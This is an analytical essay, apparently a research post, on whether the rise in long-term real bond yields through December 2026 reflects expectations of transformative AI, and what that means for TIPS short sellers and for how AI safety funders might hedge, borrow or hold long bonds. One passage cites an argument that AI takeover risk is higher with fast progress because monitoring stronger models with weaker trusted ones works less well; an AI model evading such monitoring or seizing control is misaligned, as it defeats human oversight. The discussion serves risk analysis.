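An investor who shorted long-term TIPS when Chow and colleagues published their post would have made a good profit by December 2026, though less than one who bought American shares. Yields rose substantially, but there is little sign that this was because savers came to expect transformative AI.

### Two jumps and a long flat stretch

The 30-year real yield averaged 1.42% in January 2023, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). It reached 2.48% in October, fell to 1.95% in December, climbed back to 2.50% by January 2025 and was 2.52% in February 2026. The yield therefore rose by only 0.04 percentage points over the 28 months from October 2023, while AI companies went from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2.

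The second jump began when war broke out in Iran at the end of February 2026. The yield was 2.75% when Halperin checked it for the Mercatus Center conversation on 31 March. In August the Treasury sold 30-year TIPS at 2.973%, the highest yield at an auction of these bonds since October 2001, according to Enna's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). The record covers fewer auctions than the date suggests, because the Treasury stopped selling 30-year TIPS soon after October 2001 and didn't resume until 2010. By 3 December the yield was 3.31%, according to 第一财经's *美债价格在非农前夜冲高回落* (2026), a Chinese market report.

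At the August auction, the Treasury sold more of a bond it had first sold in February. Buyers paid about $98 for each $100 of principal in February and $88.32 in August. The inflation adjustment and one coupon offset part of the drop, so the February buyers had lost about 6% in six months.

Ordinary Treasury yields followed a similar path. The 30-year yield rose from 4.63% on 27 February to a peak of 5.66% on 5 October, and was 5.42% on 3 December.

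British government bonds, or gilts, also sold off. The 30-year gilt yield reached 6.029% on 1 October, its highest since January 1998, according to Business Quarter's *UK borrowing costs hit three-decade high* (2026). By 2 November it had fallen to 5.648%, according to 每日经济新闻's *英国30年期国债收益率跌超7个基点至5.648%* (2026). Those yields are nominal, but real yields rose too, with the ten-year going from −0.2% at the end of 2022 to around its highest in more than a decade by August 2026.

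### What the short positions earned

An investor who shorted $100 of newly issued 30-year TIPS in January 2023, at that month's average yield, would have paid about $77 to buy them back in early December 2026. By then the bonds had about 26 years left, and their price before inflation adjustment had fallen by almost a third. But consumer prices had risen by about 13%, and the short seller owes that increase too.

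The same trade in an ordinary 30-year Treasury started from a yield of about 3.7%. These are rough calculations, and they assume that the broker paid the short seller the full Treasury bill rate on the sale proceeds:

| Per $100 sold short | 30-year TIPS | 30-year ordinary Treasury |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from buying back more cheaply | $23 | $24 |
| Coupons owed | −$6 | −$14 |
| Interest on the sale proceeds | $19 | $18 |
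| Profit before borrowing fees | $36 | $28 |

Interest on cash made up more than half of the profit in both cases, and the rest was the gain from the lower bond price minus the coupons. Cash paid over 5% for more than a year from mid-2023, so holding the position cost the TIPS short seller almost nothing, and the Treasury short seller earned about a percentage point a year more than the bond's coupon. Borrowing fees and less generous broker terms could easily have reduced either profit by a few dollars. Starting in late December 2022, when the real yield was 1.6%, would have made the TIPS profit about $4 smaller.

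An investor who held $100 in Treasury bills would have had about $119 by December 2026. If they had also used the bills as collateral for the TIPS short, they would have had about $155. With the ordinary Treasury short instead, they would have had about $147. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, closed at 7,291.60 in the week of Lange's article on TIPS, about 86% higher than on the day of the post. With dividends, $100 in the index would have grown to roughly $195.

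The comparison slightly understates the appeal of the short, which needs only collateral, so a wealthy investor could have held shares as well. But the short was also hard to hold. When the real yield fell by half a point between October and December 2023, the TIPS position would have lost roughly $10 of its profit. Someone who opened it in October 2023 would have made little money more than two years later.

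### Data centres, deficits and a war

The rise came from investors demanding a higher return after inflation, not from higher expected inflation. The gap between the 30-year nominal and real yields was about 2.2 points in January 2023 and 2.1 points in December 2026. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, likewise found that real rates accounted for most of the increase in ten-year yields between late February and September 2026.

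#### The case for AI borrowing

Technology companies need a lot of money to build data centres. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August 2026, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025 (Robertson 2026, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, Reuters). Vivek Paul, a strategist at the fund manager BlackRock, said the competition for capital had few recent precedents.

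This borrowing is new, so it is a much more plausible explanation for the new rise than for the first jump. Kiplinger's *AI Boom Pushes Bond Yields Higher*, a column by the investment adviser Blaine Townsend, says that companies paid for the roughly $2 trillion of AI construction since 2023 from their own cash and are only now turning to debt. Spending from cash also uses up savings, since shareholders could have invested that money elsewhere, but the sums were far smaller in 2023.

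If data centres are behind the second jump, the rise may also be self-limiting. In a note that Robertson quotes, Matt King of the research firm Satori Insights wrote that he expected real yields to keep rising until they stopped the borrowing that was driving them up. A short seller waiting for yields of 10% would then not see them, because the companies would stop building long before yields got that high.

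#### The case for deficits

The American government was on course to borrow about $1.9 trillion in 2026, or 6% of GDP. The technology companies' bond sales, even annualized, were less than a fifth of that. Robin Brooks, an economist who writes about government debt, thinks investors are charging a growing premium for the risk that public finances get out of control. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) compares companies' overall saving with that during the technology boom around 2000 and finds their present borrowing modest by that standard. Government borrowing is large by historical standards.

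Timing is a problem for this view. The deficit was also about 6% of GDP in 2023, so its size alone can't explain why yields are higher now. For the view to hold, investors must have become less tolerant of deficits as the debt grew. That is plausible, and Britain's experience fits, but the extra yield investors would demand for this reason is hard to measure separately from the other components of long-term yields.

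Governments can also push yields down. The day before the August auction, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the Treasury would double its buybacks of long-term bonds. Yields fell by about nine basis points, then regained part of the drop the next morning, according to Enna.

#### The case for inflation and central banks

Inflation was about 4% in early December, above the Federal Reserve's 2% target, and the war had raised prices. The Fed's policy rate was between 3.75% and 4%, and traders were almost certain that it would rise by another quarter of a percentage point on 9 December, according to Tiarsmith (2026), in *Bond Buyers Are Pulling the 10-Year Treasury Yield Lower*. In the year to early December, the two-year Treasury yield rose by 1.34 percentage points and the ten-year by 0.96, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). One would expect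 the shorter-term yield to rise more if the Fed was responsible.

A 30-year yield is hard to explain by monetary policy, however. If investors expected the Fed to keep short-term real rates 1.5 percentage points higher for three years, that would add only 0.15 points to the 30-year average. The Federal Reserve's *Selected Interest Rates* (2026) put the ten-year real yield at 2.40% and the 30-year at 2.96% on 4 August. By 3 December they were 2.93% and 3.31%. Roughly half of the rise in the 30-year yield came from its first ten years and half from the following 20, where the Fed's next few decisions should hardly matter.

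Central banks can also affect long yields by buying bonds. They did this on a huge scale after the pandemic began and have since stopped. The loss of this large buyer, which has nothing to do with AI, probably contributed to the first jump.

### The autumn sell-offs

Three bad weeks for AI companies in late 2026 offer a rough test of whether enthusiasm for AI had pushed yields up. If it had, yields should fall when investors are disappointed.

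In mid-October, the bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell below 80 cents on the dollar. The research firm Gartner estimated that data-centre operators would need $8.5 trillion of revenue by 2030 to earn a healthy return, compared with projected revenue of $3.6 trillion. On 15 October, the ten-year Treasury yield fell by nine basis points and the 30-year by ten. Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, points out that two inflation reports had just come in higher than expected, which would normally raise yields. He attributes the fall to investors who had begun to doubt the AI boom and so expected less economic growth.

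That is fairly good evidence that AI investment matters to bond prices, but the 30-year yield had already been falling for four days. It fell 23 basis points over five days, according to Dow Jones' *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.427%* (2026).

The November sell-off followed the midterm elections, when investors worried about tighter rules for AI and data-centre construction. Brooks calls it a natural experiment and says yields barely reacted. Two-year and ten-year yields fell that week, but the ten-year yield expected in ten years' time, where he thinks a fiscal premium should show up, did not. He concludes that deficits, not AI, have raised long yields.

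The experiment is less clean than he suggests. On the Friday, the government reported 165,000 new jobs when forecasters had expected 70,000, which would have raised yields in any week. An election can also change how large a deficit investors expect. His result would also appear if investors thought regulation would *delay* AI. A delay makes AI less likely in the next ten years and more likely in the ten after that, so ten-year yields should fall and later ones should not.

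The 30-year yield fell by only about five basis points over the week and rose by 22 the week after, its largest weekly gain since April 2025, according to Dow Jones' *30-Year Treasury Yield Rises to 5.480% This Week* (2026).

Bond yields and AI shares fell together again on 4 December 2026. The government reported that the economy had lost 6,000 jobs in November, against a forecast gain of 86,000, but the ten-year yield at first stayed near 5%. According to 中财网's *非农意外转负 AI股暴跌才是美债收益率下行主因* (2026), it fell substantially only after the stock market opened and AI shares dropped on a report that OpenAI's revenue was far below its internal targets. Nvidia lost about 7.8%. Mortgage News Daily's *Was it Data or Stocks?* (2026) describes the day's fall in yields of about seven basis points as a reasonable response to the jobs figures, but leaves open how much of it would have lasted if shares had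 held up.

In all three episodes, yields fell when there was bad news for AI companies, as the standard theory predicts. Yet yields had also tended to fall when those companies released better models. The two findings may not conflict, because investors learn from a new model what AI can do, while the autumn scares were about whether anyone would pay for the data centres. Investors who sell shares in a hurry also commonly put the money into Treasuries, whatever frightened them.

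The falls were small compared with the rise of 1.9 points since January 2023, but none of these scares ended the boom. Matthew Hornbach, a strategist quoted by Tiarsmith, expects a ten-year yield of about 3.5% by the end of 2027 if AI investment falls short and the Fed cuts rates deeply. That is roughly 1.5 points below his main forecast, and much of the difference would come from the Fed's cuts.

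### Which part belongs to the original argument

AI can raise bond yields by increasing firms' demand for capital, by raising expected consumption growth, or by making people fear extinction. A short seller of bonds gains in all three cases, but Chow and colleagues' argument about saving includes only the last two.

Nearly all the evidence linking AI to higher yields in 2026 concerns demand for capital. Paul and King both discussed companies' borrowing, and CoreWeave's troubles in October raised doubts about whether that borrowing could continue.

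There is some evidence that growth expectations have risen modestly. Hornbach says a ten-year yield near 5% implies nominal growth of about 5.5% a year for a decade. Subtracting a little over two points for inflation leaves real growth of a bit more than 3%, which would be very good for the United States but far below the growth expected from transformative AI. Even this estimate infers a lot from the yield, since the cross-country evidence shows that a 1.9-point rise in real rates typically goes with only about 0.3 points of extra expected growth.

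Fear of extinction is harder to find in market prices. It would lower the value of shares as well as bonds, but American shares have nearly doubled in price since the post. Rising profits could have hidden a small effect, but a large one would require investors to fear extinction while paying record prices for companies' distant earnings.

So the savers' response that the bet relies on has probably contributed little to the rise so far. Deficits, the end of central-bank buying, the war and AI companies' borrowing together seem enough to explain it, although nobody has a convincing way to divide it among them.

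### The most that today's yields could imply

If bond buyers are instead demanding extra yield because transformative AI may arrive, the ten-year real yield gives an upper limit on how likely they think it is to arrive within ten years, provided that AI isn't also making people save more.

The table subtracts three possible values of the yield without AI from the actual 2.93% of 3 December. The shortcut treats the remainder as the yearly probability that AI arrives. The last column uses the fuller model from the forum post, with γ = 1 and a 15% chance that AI is fatal. Its figures are higher because it allows for the value that money keeps just after aligned AI arrives:

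| Ten-year real yield without AI | Chance of AI within ten years, shortcut | Chance in the fuller model |
|---|---|---|
| −1%, about the level of late 2021 | 32% | 45% |
| 1.6%, the level at the end of 2022 | 12% | 18% |
| 1.85%, the level in early December 2025 | 10% | 15% |

The first row is close to the largest AI effect anyone could infer from the yield. It assumes that the real rates of 2021, when central banks were buying bonds and the economy was still recovering from the pandemic, were normal, and that AI caused the entire rise since. Halperin told the Mercatus Center that the rise since the pandemic was probably due to monetary policy and the fight against inflation. The other two rows attribute the whole increase since 2022 or 2025 to AI, which is still generous.

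These limits don't rule out Chow and colleagues' starting forecast. Cotra's 2022 timeline gives about a 23% chance of transformative AI within the next ten years. In the fuller model, that adds about 1.8 points to the ten-year yield, which is consistent with today's yield if the yield without AI would be about 1.2%. That is an ordinary level, so someone with Cotra's old timeline has no strong reason to think bonds are mispriced.

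Shorter timelines fit much less well. By autumn 2023, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of human-level AI before 2040 above 95%. If human-level AI meant an immediate jump to 30% growth, a chance that high would add around 12 percentage points to the ten-year yield. But the Metaculus question isn't about growth, and an investor could agree with the forecasters and still expect factories, regulators and customers to take decades to catch up. Halperin similarly distinguishes a rapid acceleration in the long run, which he thinks is possible, from 30% growth within five years, which some people in San Francisco take seriously.

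Someone who sees a 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years should expect it to add about 4.5 percentage points to the ten-year real yield. To match the observed yield, the yield without AI would have to be about −1.5%, lower than in 2021. Anyone who finds that implausible must suppose that bond buyers disagree with them about AI, or that frightened savers are holding yields down.

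## Long bonds in the portfolio of an AI safety funder

A funder of AI safety work might take a position in long bonds because it thinks other investors are wrong about AI. If it believes there is a 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years and doubts that bond yields reflect this, it expects to profit from shorting bonds, just as a hedge fund with the same beliefs would.

A funder could also agree with the market about how likely fast AI is and still want more money in one future than in another. People buy fire insurance because they want money if their house burns down, even if they don't think insurers have underestimated the risk. A funder with this mission motive holds the assets that pay most in the future where its grants would do the most good, and accepts a somewhat lower return on average.

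The two motives can conflict. A funder may think AI will come sooner than investors expect, which favours shorting bonds, but also that its grants would achieve more if AI came late, which favours holding them.

### How much more good a dollar must do

Suppose a funder with $100 million is considering moving $10 million of it from cash into a 20-year zero-coupon bond. In the slow world, the bond's yield falls by one percentage point and its price rises by 22%, a gain of $2.2 million. In the fast world, the yield rises by three points and the price falls by 45%, a loss of $4.5 million. If the two worlds are equally likely, the bond loses about $1.15 million on average. It still beats cash if a dollar does more than about twice as much good in the slow world as in the fast one.

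The answer depends heavily on the odds:

| Chance of the slow world | Good a dollar must do in the slow world, relative to the fast one |
|---|---|
| 33% | 4.1 times as much |
| 50% | 2.0 times as much |
| 67% | About the same |
| 80% | Half as much |

At a 67% probability, the bond breaks even on average. A funder who accepts those odds expects no profit from trading it, but should still buy it if a dollar does more good when AI progress is slow than when it is fast, and short it in the opposite case.

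Diminishing returns limit how much of the bond the funder should buy. Buying more leaves the funder with more money in the slow world, where each further dollar achieves less, and less money in the fast world, where each lost dollar matters more. Suppose the two worlds are equally likely, each doubling of the budget adds the same amount of good, and a dollar does three times as much good in the slow world when budgets are equal. The best holding is then 53% of the budget. If the value of an extra dollar is instead inversely proportional to the square of the budget, the best holding is 28%.

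Even the 53% holding does only as much good as increasing the budget by 1.5%. Bond prices also move for many reasons besides AI. A 20-year bond typically gains or loses about 16% in a year, and that volatility hurts a funder whose spending has diminishing returns. If most of the volatility is unrelated to AI and the funder holds the bond for five years, the best holding falls to about a quarter of the budget and the benefit falls to well under 1%, or about $650,000 on a $100 million budget. The mission motive therefore justifies a large bond position only if money is worth many times more in one world than in the other.

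### The case for holding long bonds

The main reason to think that money does more good if AI progress is slow is that there is more time to use it. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares what people could achieve if AI companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It concludes that money for preventing an AI takeover does the most good if full automation comes closer to 2035, while experienced researchers who can start work today may do the most good if it comes by 2027.

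If advanced AI arrives soon, safety work will be short of skilled people rather than money. A funder can't usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in a year or two if new organisations take that long to hire and train staff. A later arrival gives the field more time to grow. It also makes a slower transition more likely, during which funders could pay for large numbers of AI systems to work as researchers while they are about as capable as people and still under human control.

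The note also estimates that a future without a takeover would be worth more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, by 29% in one estimate and 54% in the other. If 2035 is the slow world and 2027 the fast one, a dollar would then have to reduce takeover risk by only 1.3 to 1.6 times as much in the slow world as in the fast one for the bond in the example to beat cash at equal odds.

The problem with this argument is that a 20-year bond bought in late 2026 would still have about 11 years left at the end of 2035, when a rise of three percentage points in its yield would cut its price by 28%. Unless the funder had already sold the bond, it could lose money just as its grants were becoming most useful. An eight-year bond would mature in time, but its price would rise by only about 8% if yields fell by one percentage point.

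The 2045 scenario suits the bond much better, because the bond would have only about a year left. But by the same estimates, preventing an AI takeover would be worth only about half to two-thirds as much then as in 2035, mainly because authoritarian governments would probably have more influence. Forethought also expects governments and other donors to be spending far more on safety by then, leaving fewer neglected projects. Other work, such as preventing a small group from using AI to seize power, looks more valuable if timelines are long. That work matters only if humanity avoids an AI takeover, which is more likely when AI comes later, according to the note.

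Research can also build on itself, since one good result helps the next group decide what to try. This is a reason to value worlds where AI progress is slow, but not necessarily to want bond profits in them. Research funded in 2027 has 18 years to build on itself before 2045, while research funded with bond profits in 2040 has five. A funder persuaded by this should probably spend more now.

### The case for shorting them

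Worlds where AI improves quickly are probably more dangerous. Forethought thinks the risk of AI takeover is higher in them, because many safety methods use weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones, and these methods work less well when the gap between the two grows fast. Institutions would also have less time to react. Fewer people would have worked on the problem by then, so each extra grant might matter more.

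Some large donors already reason this way. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic who gives much of his money to AI safety, has defended investing in AI companies partly by arguing that his donations are needed more if AI progresses faster.

Money could instead be worth very little to the funder if AI progress is fast, because grants might have too little time to change the outcome, however great the danger. The value of a dollar depends on how much it reduces the risk, and that reduction could be largest when the risk is moderate.

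A funder's choice also depends on whether money stays useful once AI research is automated. In Forethought's podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, the philosopher William MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss the case for spending most philanthropic money during the intelligence explosion, the period when AI systems rapidly improve AI. Charities grow slowly because they struggle to hire, and AI workers could then fill the gap. If so, profits from a short position would be useful even if they arrived late. However, MacAskill worries that giving money away well may require years of practical experience that no amount of AI labour can speed up.

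He and Davidson also think investments that do well from AI could plausibly return 10 to 100 times the money invested. A plain short position in bonds can't come close to that, because even if the bonds became worthless, short sellers would gain only what they sold the bonds for.

### Who has argued for either position

Nobody seems to have argued in print that an AI safety funder should hold long bonds because money does more good if AI progress is slow. The closest thing is Grilo's bet with Colbourn, which pays Grilo only if the world survives, but they made that bet because they disagreed about the odds of extinction.

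The published arguments for shorting bonds are also mostly about profit. Chow and colleagues encourage people who believe in short timelines to consider how much they could earn and what they could do with the money. They don't ask whether a dollar would do more good if AI progress is fast. The published work on mission hedging against AI is mostly about shares.

### Dickens's test of mission hedging

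In 2022, Michael Dickens, who writes about investing for altruists, published the most detailed analysis of mission hedging against AI progress. He asked whether AI safety donors should put their *next* dollar into AI shares or into a diversified portfolio enlarged with borrowed money. In his main model, the value of an extra dollar rises in proportion to AI progress.

He justified this by comparing research to drawing ideas from an urn. Researchers try the most promising ideas first, so each later draw is less likely to find the one they need. If AI arrives early, they will have made fewer draws, so paying for one more is worth more. He also considered a model in which researchers either solve the problem in time or fail. In that model, faster progress could make success so unlikely that money becomes less valuable, and he noted that this might favour mission leveraging. He didn't develop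 the idea or connect it to bonds.

Dickens then examined how closely AI shares follow AI progress. Across American industries from 1973 to 2013, the correlation between an industry's revenue growth and its share returns averaged only 0.21. An index of semiconductor shares had a correlation of 0.17 with AI benchmark scores, barely higher than the S&P 500's 0.15. Dickens concluded that a simple portfolio of AI shares would have a correlation with AI progress of at most 0.3, and that even a carefully designed one probably couldn't exceed 0.5.

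Mission hedging usually did worse than the diversified portfolio. He assumed that AI shares would return 7% a year, while a global portfolio of shares and bonds, leveraged to about the highest risk a donor could safely accept, would return 12%. Even in a world with fast AI progress, AI shares therefore had to beat their own average by five points to match it. They did better only if AI progress was fairly unpredictable and the shares were correlated with it strongly enough. The correlation had to be at least 0.25 if the yearly growth of AI progress had a standard deviation of 20%, and at least 0.5 if it was 10%.

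Dickens was 70% confident that donors should not mission hedge with their next dollar. This assumes they can borrow. Without borrowing, the diversified portfolio loses most of its advantage, and he thought donors who can't borrow probably should mission hedge. He also called the link between AI progress and the value of money a weak point, because he had largely made it up.

#### What the analysis implies for bonds

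Dickens never tests bonds as a hedge, long or short. They appear only as part of the diversified portfolio and in a table of historical losses. The table includes ten-year Treasury bonds bought with enough borrowed money to match the risk of his other portfolios, or about four times the investor's own money. This investment lost 95% between 1950 and 1981 as interest rates rose.

His preferred alternative to mission hedging is therefore partly a bet on slow AI progress. A donor who borrows to buy a global mix of shares and bonds owns more bonds than before, and would lose money on them if investors came to expect transformative AI.

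A short position in bonds would do badly in Dickens's test. Its average return is low or negative if investors earn a premium for owning long bonds, and it may have been negatively correlated with AI progress, since yields have so far tended to fall when companies released better closed models. But correlation is a poor way to judge this bet. Benchmark scores change every month, while a bond short is supposed to pay off once, when investors start to expect transformative AI. The size of that payoff can't be estimated from earlier data. Dickens acknowledges a related problem, which is that his estimates are mostly backward-looking and would miss a sudden acceleration.

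### AI shares and the price of insurance

AI shares are the usual choice for mission hedging because they could pay far more than shorting bonds. Their appeal depends on guesses about how useful money would be under short and long timelines. In a spreadsheet, one Effective Altruism Forum member assumed that if timelines are short, AI companies will return 20% a year for ten years and money will be ten times as useful. On those assumptions, the hedge was worth an extra 2% a year. Another member adjusted for the greater volatility of a concentrated portfolio and found a loss of about 1% a year. When the same person assumed that money would be 100 times as useful, the result was a gain of 24% a year.

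Other people may want the same protection and push up its price. *Hedging the Singularity* models this. AI agents wrote most of the paper to a specification by the Federal Reserve economist Andrew Chen. In its main example, a singularity makes the economy 50% larger but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household's consumption falls by 25%. AI companies' dividends more than triple. Households can't buy the founders' shares or companies that don't exist yet, so they buy listed AI shares as partial insurance.

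If the chance of a singularity is 1% a year, AI shares in the model cost 26.5 times their yearly dividends and other shares cost 13.3 times. That implies a return of about 5.8% on AI shares in a year without a singularity, compared with 9.7% on other shares, so the household gives up almost four percentage points of return for its insurance. Extinction risk makes the insurance less valuable, because nobody would be alive to collect. If a singularity has a 20% chance of killing everyone, the ratio of price to dividends is 1.7 times as high for AI shares as for other shares, instead of twice as high.

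A funder has no wages to lose, so it has no reason to pay for the protection AI shares offer against a singularity unless its grants would do more good after one. If they would do less good, it should leave the shares to households that need that protection.

The model doesn't price bonds, but its assumptions are enough to price them. The same 1% chance of a singularity, without extinction risk, would lower the one-year real rate by about 2.1 percentage points. In that economy, AI shares would hedge against a singularity, but shorting bonds would lose money as a singularity became more likely.

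Buying shares in AI companies may help them raise money, although Dickens cites one estimate that the effect is negligible. Critics also think donors who own AI shares have a conflict of interest when they decide whether to support a pause in AI development. A position in Treasury bonds, long or short, avoids both problems.

### Donors who already own AI shares

Much of the money for AI safety already grows when AI companies do well. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence*, a 2026 post from the funding platform Manifund, points out that many future donors have their wealth in Anthropic, OpenAI and similar companies and have promised to give some of it away.

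This matters for any donor who plans to wait. In the post's example, a donor could give $1 billion this year and provide half of all philanthropic funding. If they invest the money instead, it might grow tenfold to $10 billion. But the other donors' AI shares will have grown tenfold too, and $10 billion might then be only 1% of philanthropic funding of a trillion dollars a year. The post recommends that large donors spend 30% to 50% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. It reports that MacAskill's estimate in an unpublished draft was 5%.

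*We need unhobbled donors* likewise argues that people should give early, because the new money will probably arrive slowly and unevenly. Some of it may arrive too late. Tallinn has said that his policy of investing in start-ups and giving away the proceeds doesn't work well if timelines are very short, because he can't easily sell the shares.

Long bonds could offset this exposure. Suppose a donor's AI shares double in value in the fast world and lose 40% in the slow one, so $100 million becomes $200 million or $60 million. If each doubling of the budget adds the same amount of good, and grants are equally useful in both worlds, an extra dollar does 3.3 times as much good in the slow world because the donor has less money there. If the two worlds are equally likely, the bond beats cash when this factor is above two, as it is here. If grants were twice as useful in the fast world, the factor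 would drop to about 1.7 and the donor would be better off with cash.

The donor could also sell some shares. In this example, selling $10 million of them for cash gives up $10 million in the fast world to save $4 million in the slow one, a cost of $2.50 for each dollar moved to the slow world. The bond is slightly cheaper, at about $2.04, but only because the example assumes that AI shares rise by 30% on average. Selling shares would be better for someone who expects a smaller rise.

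Selling is also more reliable. Long bonds gained only a little when AI shares dropped in autumn 2026. On 4 December, when Nvidia lost about 7.8%, the fall in yields would have raised the price of a 20-year zero-coupon bond by only about 1.4%. A donor would have needed more than $5 of bonds to offset the loss on each dollar of Nvidia shares. In 2022, when real yields jumped, bonds and technology shares fell together, so the bonds would have added to the donor's losses.

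Offsetting makes the most sense for donors who can't sell their shares, such as employees of a private company. But these donors may also have little cash to buy bonds with.

### Borrowing to give now

Chow and colleagues suggest "impatient philanthropy" as another way to act on short timelines. A funder borrows at a fixed rate for decades and spends the money on grants immediately. Like a fixed-rate mortgage, the loan amounts to selling a long bond, and falling yields can't force the funder to close the position early. If transformative AI arrives, the remaining debt hardly matters.

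The plan works even if bond investors never change their minds about AI or a catastrophe happens without warning, because the benefit comes from grants the funder has already made.

The name plays on "patient philanthropy", an idea associated with Philip Trammell, in which funders who care equally about the present and the future save for a long time and earn interest. Chow and colleagues argue the opposite for someone who thinks transformative AI is near. That person discounts the future more heavily than the market does, and so should save less or borrow. They describe this as using the right discount rate, and say they aren't asking philanthropists to rethink their whole approach.

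Whether borrowing is worthwhile depends on the interest rate. Suppose a funder pays half a percentage point more than the government and lets the interest build up for 30 years. Suppose also that a dollar does as much good now as later, and that repayment matters only if transformative AI hasn't arrived by the end of the 30 years. At the end of 2022, when the 30-year real yield was 1.6%, each dollar borrowed would have grown to a debt of about $1.87 in constant prices, so the funder should have borrowed if it saw at least a 46% chance of transformative AI within 30 years. At the real yield of 3.31% in early December 2026, the debt would grow to about $3.07 and the required chance would rise to 67%.

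The original post's baseline timeline gives a 64% chance over 30 years. For funders who accept that estimate, it was high enough to justify borrowing in 2022 but is now just below the threshold. The threshold is higher for funders who expect money to do more good later. If a dollar would do twice as much good in a world with slow AI progress as it does today, the required chance at December's yield is about 84%. The threshold is also higher for anyone who agrees with MacAskill that money would be very useful during an intelligence explosion, since repaying the debt might then take money away from valuable grants.

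#### Who can borrow this way

Large foundations have already borrowed long-term for other reasons. During the pandemic, the Ford Foundation (2020) sold $1 billion of bonds to pay for extra grants, with $300 million due in 30 years at 2.415% and $700 million due in 50 years at 2.815%. According to a press report quoted by Philanthropy Daily, foundations had borrowed before to build headquarters, but bankers said borrowing to make grants was virtually unheard of. Ford was betting that its endowment would earn more than the interest on the bonds.

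Chronicle of Philanthropy's *2 Years On, Foundations Stand by Issuing Bonds in Pandemic* lists eight foundations that borrowed a total of about $2.9 billion in 2020 and 2021. The Bush Foundation in Minneapolis, with a $1 billion endowment, took one of the smallest loans. Its president at first thought the foundation was too small to interest the banks that arrange bond sales, but it borrowed $100 million for 30 years at 2.75%, according to the Chronicle's *Grant Maker Debt Offerings Swell to $3 Billion and Counting*.

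These loans turned out to be very profitable short positions. Ford received $1 billion, and its remaining payments are worth about $580 million when discounted at the 30-year Treasury yield of 5.42% in early December 2026. Ford's gain does not depend on whether it thought about AI.

A foundation that copied Ford now would pay roughly twice as much interest, or more. Even in 2022, the foundations that had borrowed stood by their decisions but thought they were unlikely to repeat them soon, according to Amsterdam News' *Two years on, foundations stand by issuing bonds in pandemic* (2022).

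Most people who fund AI safety don't have that option anyway. A small charity that depends on donations has no endowment to reassure lenders. An individual can take out a fixed-rate mortgage and give away money that would otherwise have gone into the house, but few people can borrow large sums for decades without collateral, as Colbourn found.

A foundation that already owns long bonds can sell them and spend the proceeds instead of borrowing. Selling reduces its exposure to rising yields just as borrowing would, without the fees or the extra interest. Borrowing is more useful to a funder that has run out of bonds and cash or doesn't want to sell its other investments.

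Donors with most of their wealth in AI shares fit that description, but they also take the biggest risk by borrowing. If AI progress is slow, their shares may fall, and they would still owe the full debt. The donor in the earlier example who borrowed $50 million against $100 million of shares would have $60 million left to cover a debt that was growing every year, and little or nothing for further grants.
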